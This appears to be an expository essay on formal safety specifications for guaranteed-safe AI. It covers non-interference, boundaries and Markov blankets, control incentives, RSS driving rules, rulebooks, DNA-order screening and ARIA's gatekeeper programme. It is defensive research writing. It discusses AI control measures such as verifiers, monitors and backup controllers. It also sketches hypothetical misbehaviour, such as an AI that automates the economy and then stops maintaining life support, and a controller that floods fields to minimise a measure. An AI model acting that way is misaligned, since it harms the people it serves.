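The standard definition comes from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. They describe a system as a machine whose users give commands and see outputs. Let w be a sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it, and let out(w, u) be what user u sees after the machine has carried out w. Let P_G(w) be what remains of w after deleting every command from a group of users G. Then G does not interfere with another group G′ if, for every sequence w and every user u in G′,

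out(w, u) = out(P_G(w), u)

One group of users does not interfere with another if the second group sees exactly what it would have seen had the first never used the machine. A variant of this definition removes only certain commands from the comparison run, rather than everything the first group did. For example, if the commands that create, change or delete a file do not interfere with a particular user, and the file did not exist at the start, the system will always report to her that the file does not exist, whatever other people have done with it.

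For the dam, we can treat the controller and the weather as users. The controller's commands are the two releases, the weather's commands are light and heavy rain, and the villagers only observe their own welfare. If the controller releases slowly and heavy rain follows, the villagers' welfare is 0.8. Without the controller's command, the gates stay shut, the dam breaks, and their welfare is 0. The outputs differ, so the controller interferes. They also differ in light rain, where welfare is 0.8 with the command and 1 without it.

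By this definition, the controller interferes even if it never opens the gates, because the definition covers every sequence of commands the machine would accept. A specification for guaranteed-safe AI concerns one policy, so a verifier would check only the sequences that policy can produce. A policy that always holds the water then passes, because it produces no commands to delete, and any policy that sometimes releases water fails.

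Strict non-interference therefore forbids the release that saves the village. Narrowing the protected part does not help. If the villagers' output showed only whether their houses had flooded, a release in light rain would not change it, and the only release that still counted as interference would be the one that saves the village. A developer could forbid only changes for the worse, but that requires a ranking of outcomes. If the default is holding the water, this rule forbids counterfactual harm as Richens and colleagues define it.

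Goguen and Meseguer meant their approach to apply to partly or even entirely manual systems. They describe four stages: finding out what security a community needs, stating it formally, modelling the system, and proving that the model meets the statement. They call only the last stage purely mathematical.

### Why one run is never enough

The record of a single season shows whether the village flooded, but not whether the controller interfered. If the controller released water slowly, the rain was heavy and welfare came out at 0.8, the record doesn't show whether the release affected welfare. Determining that requires comparing the season with a second run in which the controller did nothing.

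In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2010) distinguish properties from hyperproperties. A *property* is a set of runs, and a system has the property if each of its runs belongs to the set. A *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of runs, so whether a system has it depends on all the system's runs together. "The village never floods" is a property, and non-interference is a hyperproperty.

Engineers usually start from a loose design and make it more specific in steps. Each step removes possible runs, so a design that allowed no bad runs still allows none. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* warns that security properties tend not to hold after such steps. Suppose a design for the dam lets a siren in the village sound or stay silent at any time. Villagers who hear it learn nothing about the gates. A programmer then makes the siren sound exactly when the gates open. Every run of the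 new design was possible under the old one, but the siren now reveals what the controller did. A developer who refines a certified design therefore has to check non-interference again.

A verifier can do this by running two copies of the world model and comparing them. Davidad's sample specification is already written as such a comparison, unlike the PCTL formula for floods.

### Declaring permitted flows

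Total isolation is rarely useful, so a security policy has to specify who may affect whom. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) represents such a policy as a graph. Its nodes are *domains*, such as programs or classes of user, and an arrow from one domain to another permits information to flow directly between them in that direction. For each domain, deleting the actions of every domain with no arrow into it must leave its outputs unchanged.

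This test gives the wrong result when information is supposed to flow through an intermediary. In Rushby's main example, a device encrypts messages before they go out on a network. The plaintext side of the device has to affect the network side for messages to be sent, but it may do so only through the encryption unit or a bypass for address headers. Deleting everything the plaintext side did would change the output, so the test rejects a device that works correctly. Haigh and Young fixed this in the 1980s with a rule that an action on the plaintext side may affect the network side only if the encryption unit or the bypass acts after it.

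The same pattern fits an AI system that advises a human gatekeeper. Suppose the dam controller sends recommendations to an engineer who operates the gates. The policy has arrows from controller to engineer and from engineer to village, but none from controller to village. The controller can now take part in a rescue if the engineer acts. However, the policy puts no condition on her judgment, so she satisfies it even if she approves every recommendation without reading it. Rushby notes that specifying what the intermediaries must do is a separate problem.

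There are infinitely many command sequences, so nobody can check them one at a time. Rushby's proof method, for the version without intermediaries, reduces the task to single steps. For each domain, the verifier first says which states of the machine look the same to it. Three conditions are then enough:

- States that look the same to a domain give it the same outputs.
- If two states look the same to a domain, they still do after the same action.
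- An action by a domain that must not interfere leaves the state looking the same.

Slow release fails the third condition as soon as water reaches the fields, so no one needs to simulate a whole season.

The version of non-interference that allows intermediaries proved hard to get right. Goguen and Meseguer later recognised that their first treatment was incorrect. Rushby argues that Haigh and Young's proof method was also incorrect, and he had a computer check his own. Each of these attempts was only a few lines of mathematics written by specialists, so people who audit safety specifications can expect similar trouble.

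Several aircraft functions now share one computer. A fault in one function must not disturb the others, but the functions also have to exchange data. Di Vito (1999), in *A Model of Cooperative Noninterference for Integrated Modular Avionics*, gives a formal model for showing that the functions have no unintended effects on each other even though they communicate in controlled ways.

### The seL4 proof

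The strongest result of this kind concerns seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor. *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray et al., 2013) gives a computer-checked proof that its actual code, 8,830 lines of C, satisfies a form of non-interference with intermediaries. One partition of the machine can affect what another observes only along arrows in the declared policy, either directly or through other partitions.

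The proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a small amount of assembly code work correctly. It also requires a particular set-up in which, for example, the partitions take turns on a fixed schedule, so that no program can signal to another by varying how much processor time it uses. Under these assumptions, the proof covers any program run on the machine, including a hostile one.

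The seL4 theorem does not cover timing. A program can infer information about other programs by measuring how long its own memory accesses take, and the formal model has no variable for those times. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that use such measurements to read secrets from ordinary processors. The theorem remained true because its model omits timing. A valley or a human being has far more unmodelled channels than a processor does.

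### From machines to people

Davidad calls his bet on a list of prohibitions the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis*, where "deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions. He expects that some suitable condition would follow from everything people would endorse on full reflection, and would in turn imply that the AI does not kill everyone. During an early period, while the AI builds planetary-scale infrastructure, it would be responsible only for violations that its own actions caused.

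His optimism came largely from work on boundaries by the researchers Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant. In 2024 he marked the 2022 draft as largely outdated but kept his interest in boundaries. In a dialogue from that year, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he says his goal is formal rules against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation.

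Boundaries are attractive because they might be easier to find than preferences. For example, one can respect a bacterium by leaving its membrane intact, without working out what it wants. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes Critch as saying he wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. His examples include a cell membrane, a fence around a family's yard, a digital firewall and a national border.

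### Boundaries as Markov blankets

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, divides the complete state of the world at each moment into four parts:

- V, the *viscera*, is the inside of the living system.
- A, the *active boundary*, consists of features that the inside mostly controls, such as a person's speech.
- P, the *passive boundary*, consists of features that the environment mostly controls, such as the light on her eyes.
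- E is the environment.

A boundary should separate V from E, so that each affects the other only by way of A and P. Statisticians call a set of variables that screens off one part of a model from the rest a *Markov blanket*. Critch's version is directed, because influence goes out through A and comes in through P. It is also approximate, since every real boundary leaks. He measures the inward leak, or *infiltration*, as

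Infil = Agg over t of I( (V_t+1, A_t+1) ; E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t )

Here I(X; Y | Z) is the *conditional mutual information*, the number of bits that someone who already knows Z learns about X by observing Y. Agg combines the values over time, for example by taking the average or maximum. Infiltration is zero if the system's state and perceptions already contain all the information that the environment could provide about the system's next state and actions. *Exfiltration* is the reverse leak, from the system to its environment, and corresponds to a loss of privacy.

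Critch's definition also requires the inside and the boundary to jointly follow a decision rule that keeps this arrangement going. A decision rule is good in this sense if it predicts what the system does and continues to predict it, even if the rule is unwise. Killing a system ends the pattern, so the system no longer meets the definition.

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* turns the measure into a safety condition by defining a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. It suggests that an AI system might find these blankets by inferring causal structure from observations. The discussion there raises the difficulty that living things move. When a grasshopper jumps, different matter makes up its surface and surroundings, so a fixed list of variables no longer separates it from the world. One reply is that a blanket can consist of statistical features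 that travel with the grasshopper, though its proponent admits he can't fully explain how to define them.

### A constant flood carries no information

Mutual information is a poor measure of influence. Suppose the dam controller tosses a fair coin each season to choose between holding and slow release. A villager who knows the weather starts the season with one bit of uncertainty about the choice and can then infer it from her welfare, so the controller has transmitted 1 bit. If the controller always releases slowly, her welfare is always 0.8 and she learns nothing from it, so the controller transmits 0 bits even though it floods the fields every season.

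| Policy | Bits transmitted, given the weather | Share of seasons in which villagers fare differently than under holding |
|---|---|---|
| Always hold | 0 | 0 |
| Hold or release slowly, by coin toss | 1 | 0.5 |
| Release slowly in 99 seasons out of 100 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| Always release slowly | 0 | 1 |

Releasing in one season out of a hundred would also transmit 0.08 bits. The middle column measures how much the controller's behavior varies, and a perfectly reliable influence does not vary.

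Critch's own measure gives a stranger result because his environment includes the weather. Let the villagers' welfare be the inside, and suppose that flood water doesn't count as a perception. When the controller always holds, the rain decides whether the village floods, and infiltration is 0.47 bits per season. When it always releases slowly, infiltration is 0. A controller that minimised infiltration would therefore flood the fields every year. Flooding the whole village every year, if the controller could do it, would also bring infiltration to 0, because the outcome would never vary.

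The opposite error can also occur. If the controller and the villagers read the same weather forecast, the controller's plans and the villagers' sandbags will share information although neither affects the other. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean made a similar complaint about Nondeducibility, a rival of non-interference that he considered a theory of information sharing rather than information flow. He also found it very tricky to treat causal factors properly.

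Intervening on the controller avoids both errors. Setting its action to holding while keeping the rain the same changes the villagers' welfare in every season of the constant policy, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Setting its plans by hand would leave the sandbags where they are. But the comparison needs an alternative action, so it again depends on the choice of baseline, as it did for side effects.

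### Prediction error and some verdicts

Davidad also uses a counterfactual test. In a January 2024 comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, he explained that a boundary divides up a simplified causal model of the world and need not correspond to a surface in space. *Piercing* the boundary means making this model predict worse than it otherwise would have. He measures the model's error against that of the best model that has the same parts but allows any influence across the boundary, which removes errors unrelated to the boundary.

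A commenter had asked which of a list of actions would count. Davidad's answers show how much such a rule leaves out.

| What someone does to you | Piercing? | Davidad's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Talks and distracts you | Probably not | Speech uses the normal flow of information through the senses |
| Destroys all your food sources | Almost surely not | Separate goals must provide for food and water |
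| Has a cure for your disease and keeps it | Definitely not | Omitting a benefit is not a counterfactual impact |
| Encloses your house in concrete with you inside | Probably | People can normally walk to nearby streets |
| Gives you free food that you would have bought | Probably not | You can still decline it |
| Offers a bad trade, knowing that an advert you saw will make you accept | Definitely not | The offer exploits a tendency without corrupting it |
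| Shows you the advert | Maybe | It depends on whether the advert works like ordinary human influence |

The concrete case suggests that this approach would detect the constant flood. If the simplified model predicts that villagers can normally walk onto their fields, a permanent flood makes that prediction wrong, even though the flood never varies. But the result depends on what counts as normal. Davidad accepts that if someone is already imprisoned, more concrete adds no new prediction error. In a valley where the fields have always flooded, one more flooded season might add none either.

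### Consent

A surgeon who removes a tumour cuts through the patient's skin and changes the inside of her body. By any of the measures above, this is a serious violation, and an overly strict system for protecting boundaries would stop the operation. Davidad uses this case to explain why he wants a theory of *boundary protocols*, rules by which people open their boundaries to each other. He considers Critch's full vision of such protocols better than his own plan, but in 2024 he did not see how to work out the mathematics.

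In Critch's example, two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex lets Bailey's decision rule keep running, and Bailey opens its membrane by following that rule, the DNA that enters crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. Critch speculates that protocols for respecting boundaries tend to emerge wherever living systems form colonies, and suspects that someone could prove a theorem about this. He also cites the Belmont Report, the American statement of ethics for research on human subjects, as a careful account of how a powerful institution should respect people's autonomy.

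Goguen and Meseguer's model of computer security partly solves this problem. In the model, a table records what each user may do, and users can change the table by passing permissions to one another. A policy can make non-interference conditional on the table. The patient could grant the surgeon permission to operate and later withdraw it, and the rule would forbid any effect on her body in every run without that permission. In the dam example, a rule that forbade releases without the village council's permission would allow a rescue whenever the council asked for one.

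This determines who must agree, but a permission recorded in a table doesn't show that the consent was informed or voluntary. The patient may have misunderstood the operation, or signed because someone frightened her. An unconscious patient can't give permission at all, and neither can a village whose telephone lines are down. Consent also does not cancel every violation, according to the dialogue in the compilation, which gives no rule for when it does.

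### Trouble that crosses no boundary

An AI system that protected boundaries could help to stop violence and pandemics, which come from outside the body, but, according to a summary of davidad's plan quoted in the compilation, it would probably have to leave cancer alone. Treating cancer means crossing the body's boundary, while letting the disease take its course violates no boundary. The dam rescue raises the same problem, except that with cancer the danger is already inside the boundary.

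Davidad accepts such results because the prohibitions are meant to secure only a minimum. He would add a handful of positive goals, such as clean water, food and a breathable atmosphere. A critic in the compilation describes a case that seems to need much more. An AI system automates the entire economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines that keep them alive. Everyone dies, even though nobody has crossed anyone's boundary. The compiler replies that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. This reply extends boundaries to cover agreements, which do not appear in a causal diagram of skin and senses. It also does not protect people to whom the AI made no promise.

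People can also suffer harm at a distance. A commenter on the membranes post points out that if Bob wants to hurt Steve, he could create minds that Steve would care about and hurt them, without ever telling Steve. Steve's inner state is the same as it would have been otherwise, so no measure of effects on Steve can detect a violation. Whether this harms Steve is an old question in philosophy, but a boundary rule, by construction, doesn't count it as harm.

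### Breath, law and custom

Any usable non-interference rule has to tolerate some exchange between people, because a strict one would forbid even breathing out, which changes the air that everyone else in the room breathes. Critch's measure allows anything that arrives through the passive boundary. Interactions within a person's normal "operating conditions" are acceptable to davidad, but he would still count a sound that causes damage as a violation.

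Both approaches need a limit, and the causal diagram doesn't contain one. A commenter on davidad's dialogue asks how much of a toxin you can expose someone to before you violate her boundary. His examples range from the carbon dioxide in a breath to a little alcohol to a lot of it, and he finds it hard to think of a single rule that covers them all. Public health authorities set such limits for pollutants by weighing harms against costs. A verifier could use their figures, but the protection would then come from the authorities' judgment.

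The same commenter observes that property rights and a town's territory vary with law and custom. He also asks when a baby gets a boundary of its own and whether euthanasia always violates one. He sees an advantage in letting people choose the boundaries, because developers could build systems around those the law already protects. In the dam example, slow release in light rain leaves the villagers' boundary untouched if it ends at their walls, but violates it every time if it includes the fields they own. Developers could find the right boundary in a land registry, but not through causal discovery.

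This weakens the claim that boundaries are more objective than preferences. Membranes and skin support the claim, but a boundary that follows a fence or a statute records an earlier agreement among people with conflicting preferences. Such a boundary may still be better to write into a specification than preferences are, since many people have already accepted it and courts have worked out some of the hard cases.

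### Harm through permitted messages

Persuasion is the most serious gap for AI systems that talk to people. Infiltration is conditional on P, so anything that reaches a person through her senses counts as zero infiltration, however much it changes her. A controller could persuade the villagers to tear down their own flood wall without infiltrating anything. Non-interference with intermediaries has the same gap, because a message the policy permits can have any content.

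Davidad calls manipulation a weak point of the concept. He considers even established advertising patterns pretty bad, but he would count only unprecedented forms of influence as violations. He therefore suggests two additional rules for manipulation. The first forbids autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans, and human-level AI supervisors reject any action they can read as a meaningful message. The second uses a formal criterion for deception, which has to describe people's mental states as beliefs about the world, though he concedes that this description is not entirely accurate.

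The first of these would exclude most of what people now use AI for. It also depends on the supervisors recognising messages, and an AI system that opens a gate at an odd hour may or may not be sending one. The second would let useful conversation continue, but the verifier would need a world model that includes what people believe, which is much harder to build than a model of a valley.

One participant in the discussion of Markov blankets doubts that ruling out unknown channels achieves much if an attacker can still use the known ones. He thinks the only responsible course for someone facing a hostile superintelligence might be to take in no information for a very long time. Another critic, writing under the membranes post, claims that no reasonably precise definition of a membrane can be useful and also come close to guaranteeing safety. Either there will be easy ways to torture someone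 without piercing their membrane, or the definition will be so broad that people pierce each other's membranes all the time and everything depends on implied consent. A reply fairly objects that the critic has not shown this for every possible definition. But the definitions by Critch and davidad do have the first problem, as davidad's own verdict on destroying food sources shows.

### No incentive to influence

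A weaker condition allows the AI to affect a protected variable as long as it gains nothing by doing so. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an *instrumental control incentive* for this purpose. Suppose an agent makes its best decision, but a variable X takes the value that a different decision would have given it, while everything else still follows from the decision the agent made. If this could change the agent's utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. For a single decision, a causal diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility.

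This is easy to check from a diagram, but it gives limited protection. Suppose the dam controller is rewarded only for the reservoir's final level. Holding gives an average level of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, compared with 1 for slow release and 0 for fast release, so the controller holds. The flood is not on any path to its reward, so it has no incentive to influence whether the village floods, yet it still floods the village in one season out of ten. A controller rewarded for the villagers' welfare fails the test because it does have an incentive to influence them.

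The condition makes more sense for manipulation, where the danger comes from a system that searches for ways to change people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) removes the incentive to do this by rewarding an agent only for effects that do not pass through a "delicate" variable, such as a user's opinions. A news recommender trained this way would get no reward for making its readers' opinions more predictable. It might still change them by accident, so the method suits things that withstand accidents better than they withstand deliberate pressure, unlike village walls below a dam.

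Dalrymple and colleagues' most cautious predicate applies the same condition to every variable, requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world.

### Power that nobody uses

A further objection from political philosophy applies to every form of non-interference. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere whenever he liked, so the slave has to keep him in a good mood. On this *republican* view, freedom is *non-domination*, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere with you arbitrarily.

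If closed gates are the baseline, a dam controller that always holds water back never interferes with the villagers, but it could flood their fields tomorrow. The *capacity* of a channel, a measure from information theory, accounts for this unused power. It is the most information that anyone could send through the channel by choosing its inputs. From the controller to the villagers, the capacity is 1 bit per season, since their welfare depends on whether the controller releases water but not on how fast. It is the same whether the controller holds forever or floods the fields every year. Goguen and Meseguer's original definition is also sensitive to unused power, because it covers every command that a user could give. Checking only the commands that a policy will produce misses this power.

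Defenders of guaranteed-safe AI can reply that a verified policy does not act on whim. If the proof is right and the policy cannot change, the controller will never open the gates, and nobody has to please it to keep them closed. This answers the objection for the software, but the operator can usually replace the software. The operator then holds the power to open the gates, and a certificate for the current policy does not cover the next one.

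Pettit accepts some power over others, because he does not consider interference arbitrary if it has to track the interests and ideas of the people it affects. Releasing water could require the villagers' permission, which they could revoke, and a rule could forbid any change to the software without their agreement. A verifier could check both conditions if the world model included the operator, the update process and the council. The problem is harder for davidad's "night watchman", a single powerful AI that guarantees everyone's basic security and otherwise leaves them alone. It has to be able to overpower anyone who attacks a neighbour, so it would have great power over everybody, and if people could easily revoke that power, they might lose its protection.

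## Safety predicates written for particular systems

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye wanted a safety condition that a verifier could check and that still allowed normal driving. They rejected a strict rule of non-interference, under which a car could change lanes only if no one behind it had to slow down, because such a car would block traffic.

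Driving is a favourable case for writing safety predicates, because engineers understand the physics of braking well and traffic law already settles many questions about who must give way. Even so, the conditions engineers have written for cars fall short of "no harm".

### Never the cause of an accident

No car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident. When other cars surround it, any of them can crash into it, and it has no room to get away. Cars get surrounded like this on every highway with more than two lanes, so a car could avoid the risk only by staying parked.

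Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore require only that the car never *cause* an accident. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses one interpretation of the legal duty of care mathematically. It formalises five common-sense rules: don't run into the car ahead, don't cut in recklessly, don't force your way through when others should yield, take care where you can't see far, and prevent any accident you can without causing another.

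"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues for a formal rule over road testing because testing would require too much driving. Human drivers cause roughly one death per million hours, and the paper assumes that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Checking that would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start again after every change to the planning software. Even a billion hours without a fatal accident would leave some doubt, since a car that averages one per billion hours has a 37% chance of achieving that.

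### The following distance

For the car ahead, RSS sets a minimum distance. Suppose the front car brakes hard without warning. The car behind takes a moment to respond, during which it might even be speeding up, and then it brakes too. The distance is safe if the rear car still stops in time:

d = max{0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)}

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the response time. The rear car's acceleration is at most a during the response time, and it then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B.

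If two cars are both travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 31 m in the first second and reaches 32 m/s. Braking at b, it then needs another 128 m to stop. The front car, braking at B, stops within 56.25 m. The minimum distance between them is therefore 31 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 m, or about 3.4 seconds of driving at the initial speed.

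That figure depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 102.75 m |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 79.1 m |
| Rear car also brakes at 8 m/s² | 38.75 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 114 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 159 m |

Assuming the front car could stop instantly is the safest choice, but it means keeping as much distance from a moving car as from a wall, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say traffic could not flow normally that way. They want regulators to set the values. B is a rule about how hard a driver may expect the car in front to brake, rather than a measurement of that car's brakes, which the car behind can't know.

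Once the distance falls below the minimum, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake by at least b until the distance is safe again. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions uses induction. Each dangerous period starts at exactly the minimum distance, which leaves enough room to respond and brake, so it ends without a crash. The same argument covers the next period, so a verifier doesn't have to examine every possible future.

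On a road with many cars, the car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each neighbour and obeys the lowest. This works because no rule requires a car to speed up. If cars also had to accelerate away from a vehicle closing in from behind, a car between a tailgater and a braking lorry could not obey both rules. Similar rules cover oncoming traffic, sideways movement and junctions. The paper proves that no cars collide on a multi-lane road where every car complies.

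The minimum distance guarantees that a simple fallback, braking, will still work. Dalrymple describes a general version of this idea for AI controllers. Before each action takes effect, a verifier must certify that a simple backup controller could very probably still bring the system to a safe state after it. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over. At the dam, such a check would allow the controller to hold the water back for as long as opening the gates could still save the village. In the version with a single decision per season, the controller cannot open the gates later, so holding the water back fails the check.

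### What the driving proof leaves out

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to check the following-distance rule. It models the cars' motion as continuous, lets them make any control choice the rules allow, and proves that they never collide lengthwise. It also translates the model into Python in a way that preserves the proof, so that engineers can compare the model's behaviour with a simulator's.

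*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes a different criticism of RSS, that its rules are expressed as equations of motion, which makes it hard to work out what they jointly imply. The paper restates the rules in deontic logic, as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. It notes that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a given society accepts.

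The proof also assumes that the car sees correctly and that its brakes work. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with perception errors separately, through redundant sensors and a statistical argument that they say needs about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. This part of the safety case still relies on testing, although 100,000 hours is far less than a billion.

The largest gap between RSS and "no harm" comes from the word "cause". Suppose the two cars above are driving exactly 102.75 m apart, and the front driver brakes at 10 m/s² because a child has run into the road. In the worst case, the rear car speeds up for the full second, can brake no harder than 4 m/s² and has no room to swerve, so it hits the front car at about 9.5 m/s. The rear car has obeyed every rule. Read literally, RSS makes the front driver responsible, because he braked harder than the others were entitled to expect.

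RSS sets duties in advance and assigns blame to whoever breaks one. This differs from causation in the sense of Beckers and colleagues, who would ask whether the crash would have happened if the rear car had kept a longer distance. RSS is closer to the default actions of Richens and colleagues, under which a doctor and a passer-by can leave the same patient untreated and only the doctor does harm. RSS may be the right predicate for a company that expects to be sued, but the people in the front car could reasonably want a different one.

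### Rulebooks

Sometimes every available action breaks a rule. A car approaching an obstacle fast may have to choose between hitting it and crossing a double line, and a condition that is only true or false gives no guidance when no action satisfies it. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method they used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. A *rule* is a function that scores how badly an outcome violates some requirement, with 0 for full compliance. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with a ranking, which may be incomplete. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

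The scores matter most when a violation is unavoidable. A speed-limit rule that returned only 0 or 1 would not reward a car for slowing down once it had broken the limit, so Censi and colleagues score the time spent above it. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Of the driving rules here, this is the closest to a measure of harm, though the same energy injures a pedestrian and a belted passenger very differently.

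For the dam, suppose the rules concern flooding in the village, flooding in the fields and loss of water. The paper scores finished outcomes, so an engineer also has to decide how to score an action whose outcome is uncertain. Here the average score is enough. Even without a ranking, the rulebook rules out fast release, which is no better than slow release on any rule and loses more water. Choosing between holding and slow release requires ranking the village against the fields. If the village comes first, slow release is preferred. That would be true even if heavy rain came once in a million years, because a ranking allows no trade-offs. The farmers would then lose their crops every season to prevent a flood that almost never happens.

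Rankings can also conflict with harm reduction, as one of the paper's experiments shows. The researchers gave the planner of a Renault Zoe false input showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed 12.9 m to stop and a collision was certain.

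- When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the other lane. This gave the car more room to brake and lowered its speed at impact.
- When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above collisions caused by others, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was on the wrong side of the road, at a higher speed.

Censi and colleagues say that the second ranking fully captures the idea of RSS. This overstates the match, since the ranking doesn't include a safe distance. It does isolate the part of RSS about blame, and here that part led to the harder crash. The choice is defensible because the vehicle in the other lane was where it should have been, but it puts fairness ahead of minimizing the impact.

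NuTonomy's code used about 15 rules for a limited operating area. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen priority groups. They consider every priority below human safety open to debate, and they want governments to settle the priorities for safety and liability after public discussion. Their main theorem shows that a manufacturer can refine the official rulebook by ranking rules that the regulator left unranked, merging rules of equal rank, or adding new rules at the bottom, without reversing any of the rulebook's strict preferences.

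A certificate of compliance with a rulebook shows that the car picked one of its least bad options, which can still be terrible. Dalrymple and colleagues use rulebooks in their sketch of a guaranteed-safe car and add a smaller core specification for a backup system. The full rulebook applies only in the scenarios that the world model covers. While the car drives, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold and hand control to the backup if they don't.

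### Screening DNA orders

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch another guaranteed-safe application, which would screen orders sent to companies that make DNA. The specification is to reject sequences that could be used to make pathogens, toxins or other harmful substances, and to accept those with uses that benefit people. The world model describes the relationship between molecular structure and disease. A "bioengineering agent" would verify, for each sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound.

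The same paper lists a much easier version among near-term projects that need no complex specification: a synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. With a fixed list of forbidden sequences, the predicate is a string comparison, and a verifier could prove that the machine always performs it. The certificate would cover only the list. Different DNA sequences can encode the same protein, so a screen for exact matches would miss a gene rewritten in an equivalent sequence. A customer could also order a long sequence in short pieces from different companies. A broader matching rule would catch more of these cases, but the machine would still only compare text, and would rely on the people who compiled the list to know which sequences are dangerous.

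The ambitious version has to predict danger, and no formula like the one for braking can do that. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that have to come from data. Some of those data cannot be collected. Engineers can measure a car's brakes on a test track, but testing whether a suspected pathogen spreads would require building it, which the screen is meant to prevent.

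Many theories about an unfamiliar sequence will therefore fit the evidence. Under the cautious rule of Bengio and colleagues, a single plausible theory that predicts danger is enough to refuse the order. Such caution would satisfy most safety conditions, since a machine that refuses everything never does anything unsafe, but this specification also requires the screen to accept useful sequences. When nobody understands a sequence, somebody has to decide whether to relax the requirement to refuse dangerous sequences or the requirement to accept useful ones.

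False alarms make that decision expensive. Suppose one order in 100,000 is dangerous, and the screen catches 99% of dangerous orders but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million orders, it would flag about 10,000, of which about 10 would be dangerous.

The predicate also concerns what a sequence *could* do, while harm depends on how someone uses it. A vaccine laboratory and an attacker may order the same gene. RSS has a similar gap between breaking a rule and injuring someone, but in driving any injury follows within seconds and through physics. An epidemic would follow a DNA order only after months of laboratory work and would depend on a person's intentions, and the sequence encodes neither.

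### ARIA's plan for a gatekeeper

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, the programme that Dalrymple set up to build guaranteed-safe systems. In his 2024 thesis, he aimed to demonstrate a "gatekeeper", a set of AI tools that would let another AI system act only within agreed limits. Some tools would help experts write world models and specifications, and people would review every change. Others would search for proofs, and a training process would shape the final controller so that such proofs could succeed.

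The programme was to end with a working demonstration of a certified system outperforming existing operations in at least one narrow domain worth billions of pounds. Candidates included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, running clinical trials and allocating mobile-phone signals. Dalrymple looked for domains with a solid scientific consensus, behaviour that is predictable in principle, good measurements and an existing controller for comparison. Grid balancing plausibly meets all four criteria, while judging the danger of new DNA sequences would fail the requirement for scientific consensus.

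His larger hope was that companies and governments would come to believe that gatekeepers work and agree to use frontier AI only inside them. He thought such an agreement could be stable if the whole effort took less than 15 years and the certified systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way.

### The change of course

ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning part, but cancelled that plan in November 2025 while still recruiting. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected ordinary AI development to supply many of the capabilities the money was meant to buy. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems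 and air traffic control, whose connections used to run over dedicated wires and now often cross the open internet.

In 2026 ARIA also dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications. It said AI had advanced faster than it had projected, which had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper cannot protect the public from systems that people run without it. Existing first-round projects could finish. Researchers on one of them, about pharmaceutical supply chains, had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes.

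Nora Ammann took over as programme director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann redirects the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. She considers timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow less likely than before and instead emphasises making society more resilient. The tooling work also covers eliciting people's preferences and helping them audit specifications. Applications start with cybersecurity, where an earlier American programme showed that verified components, including seL4, could withstand sustained attack by expert testers, even aboard a crewed helicopter.

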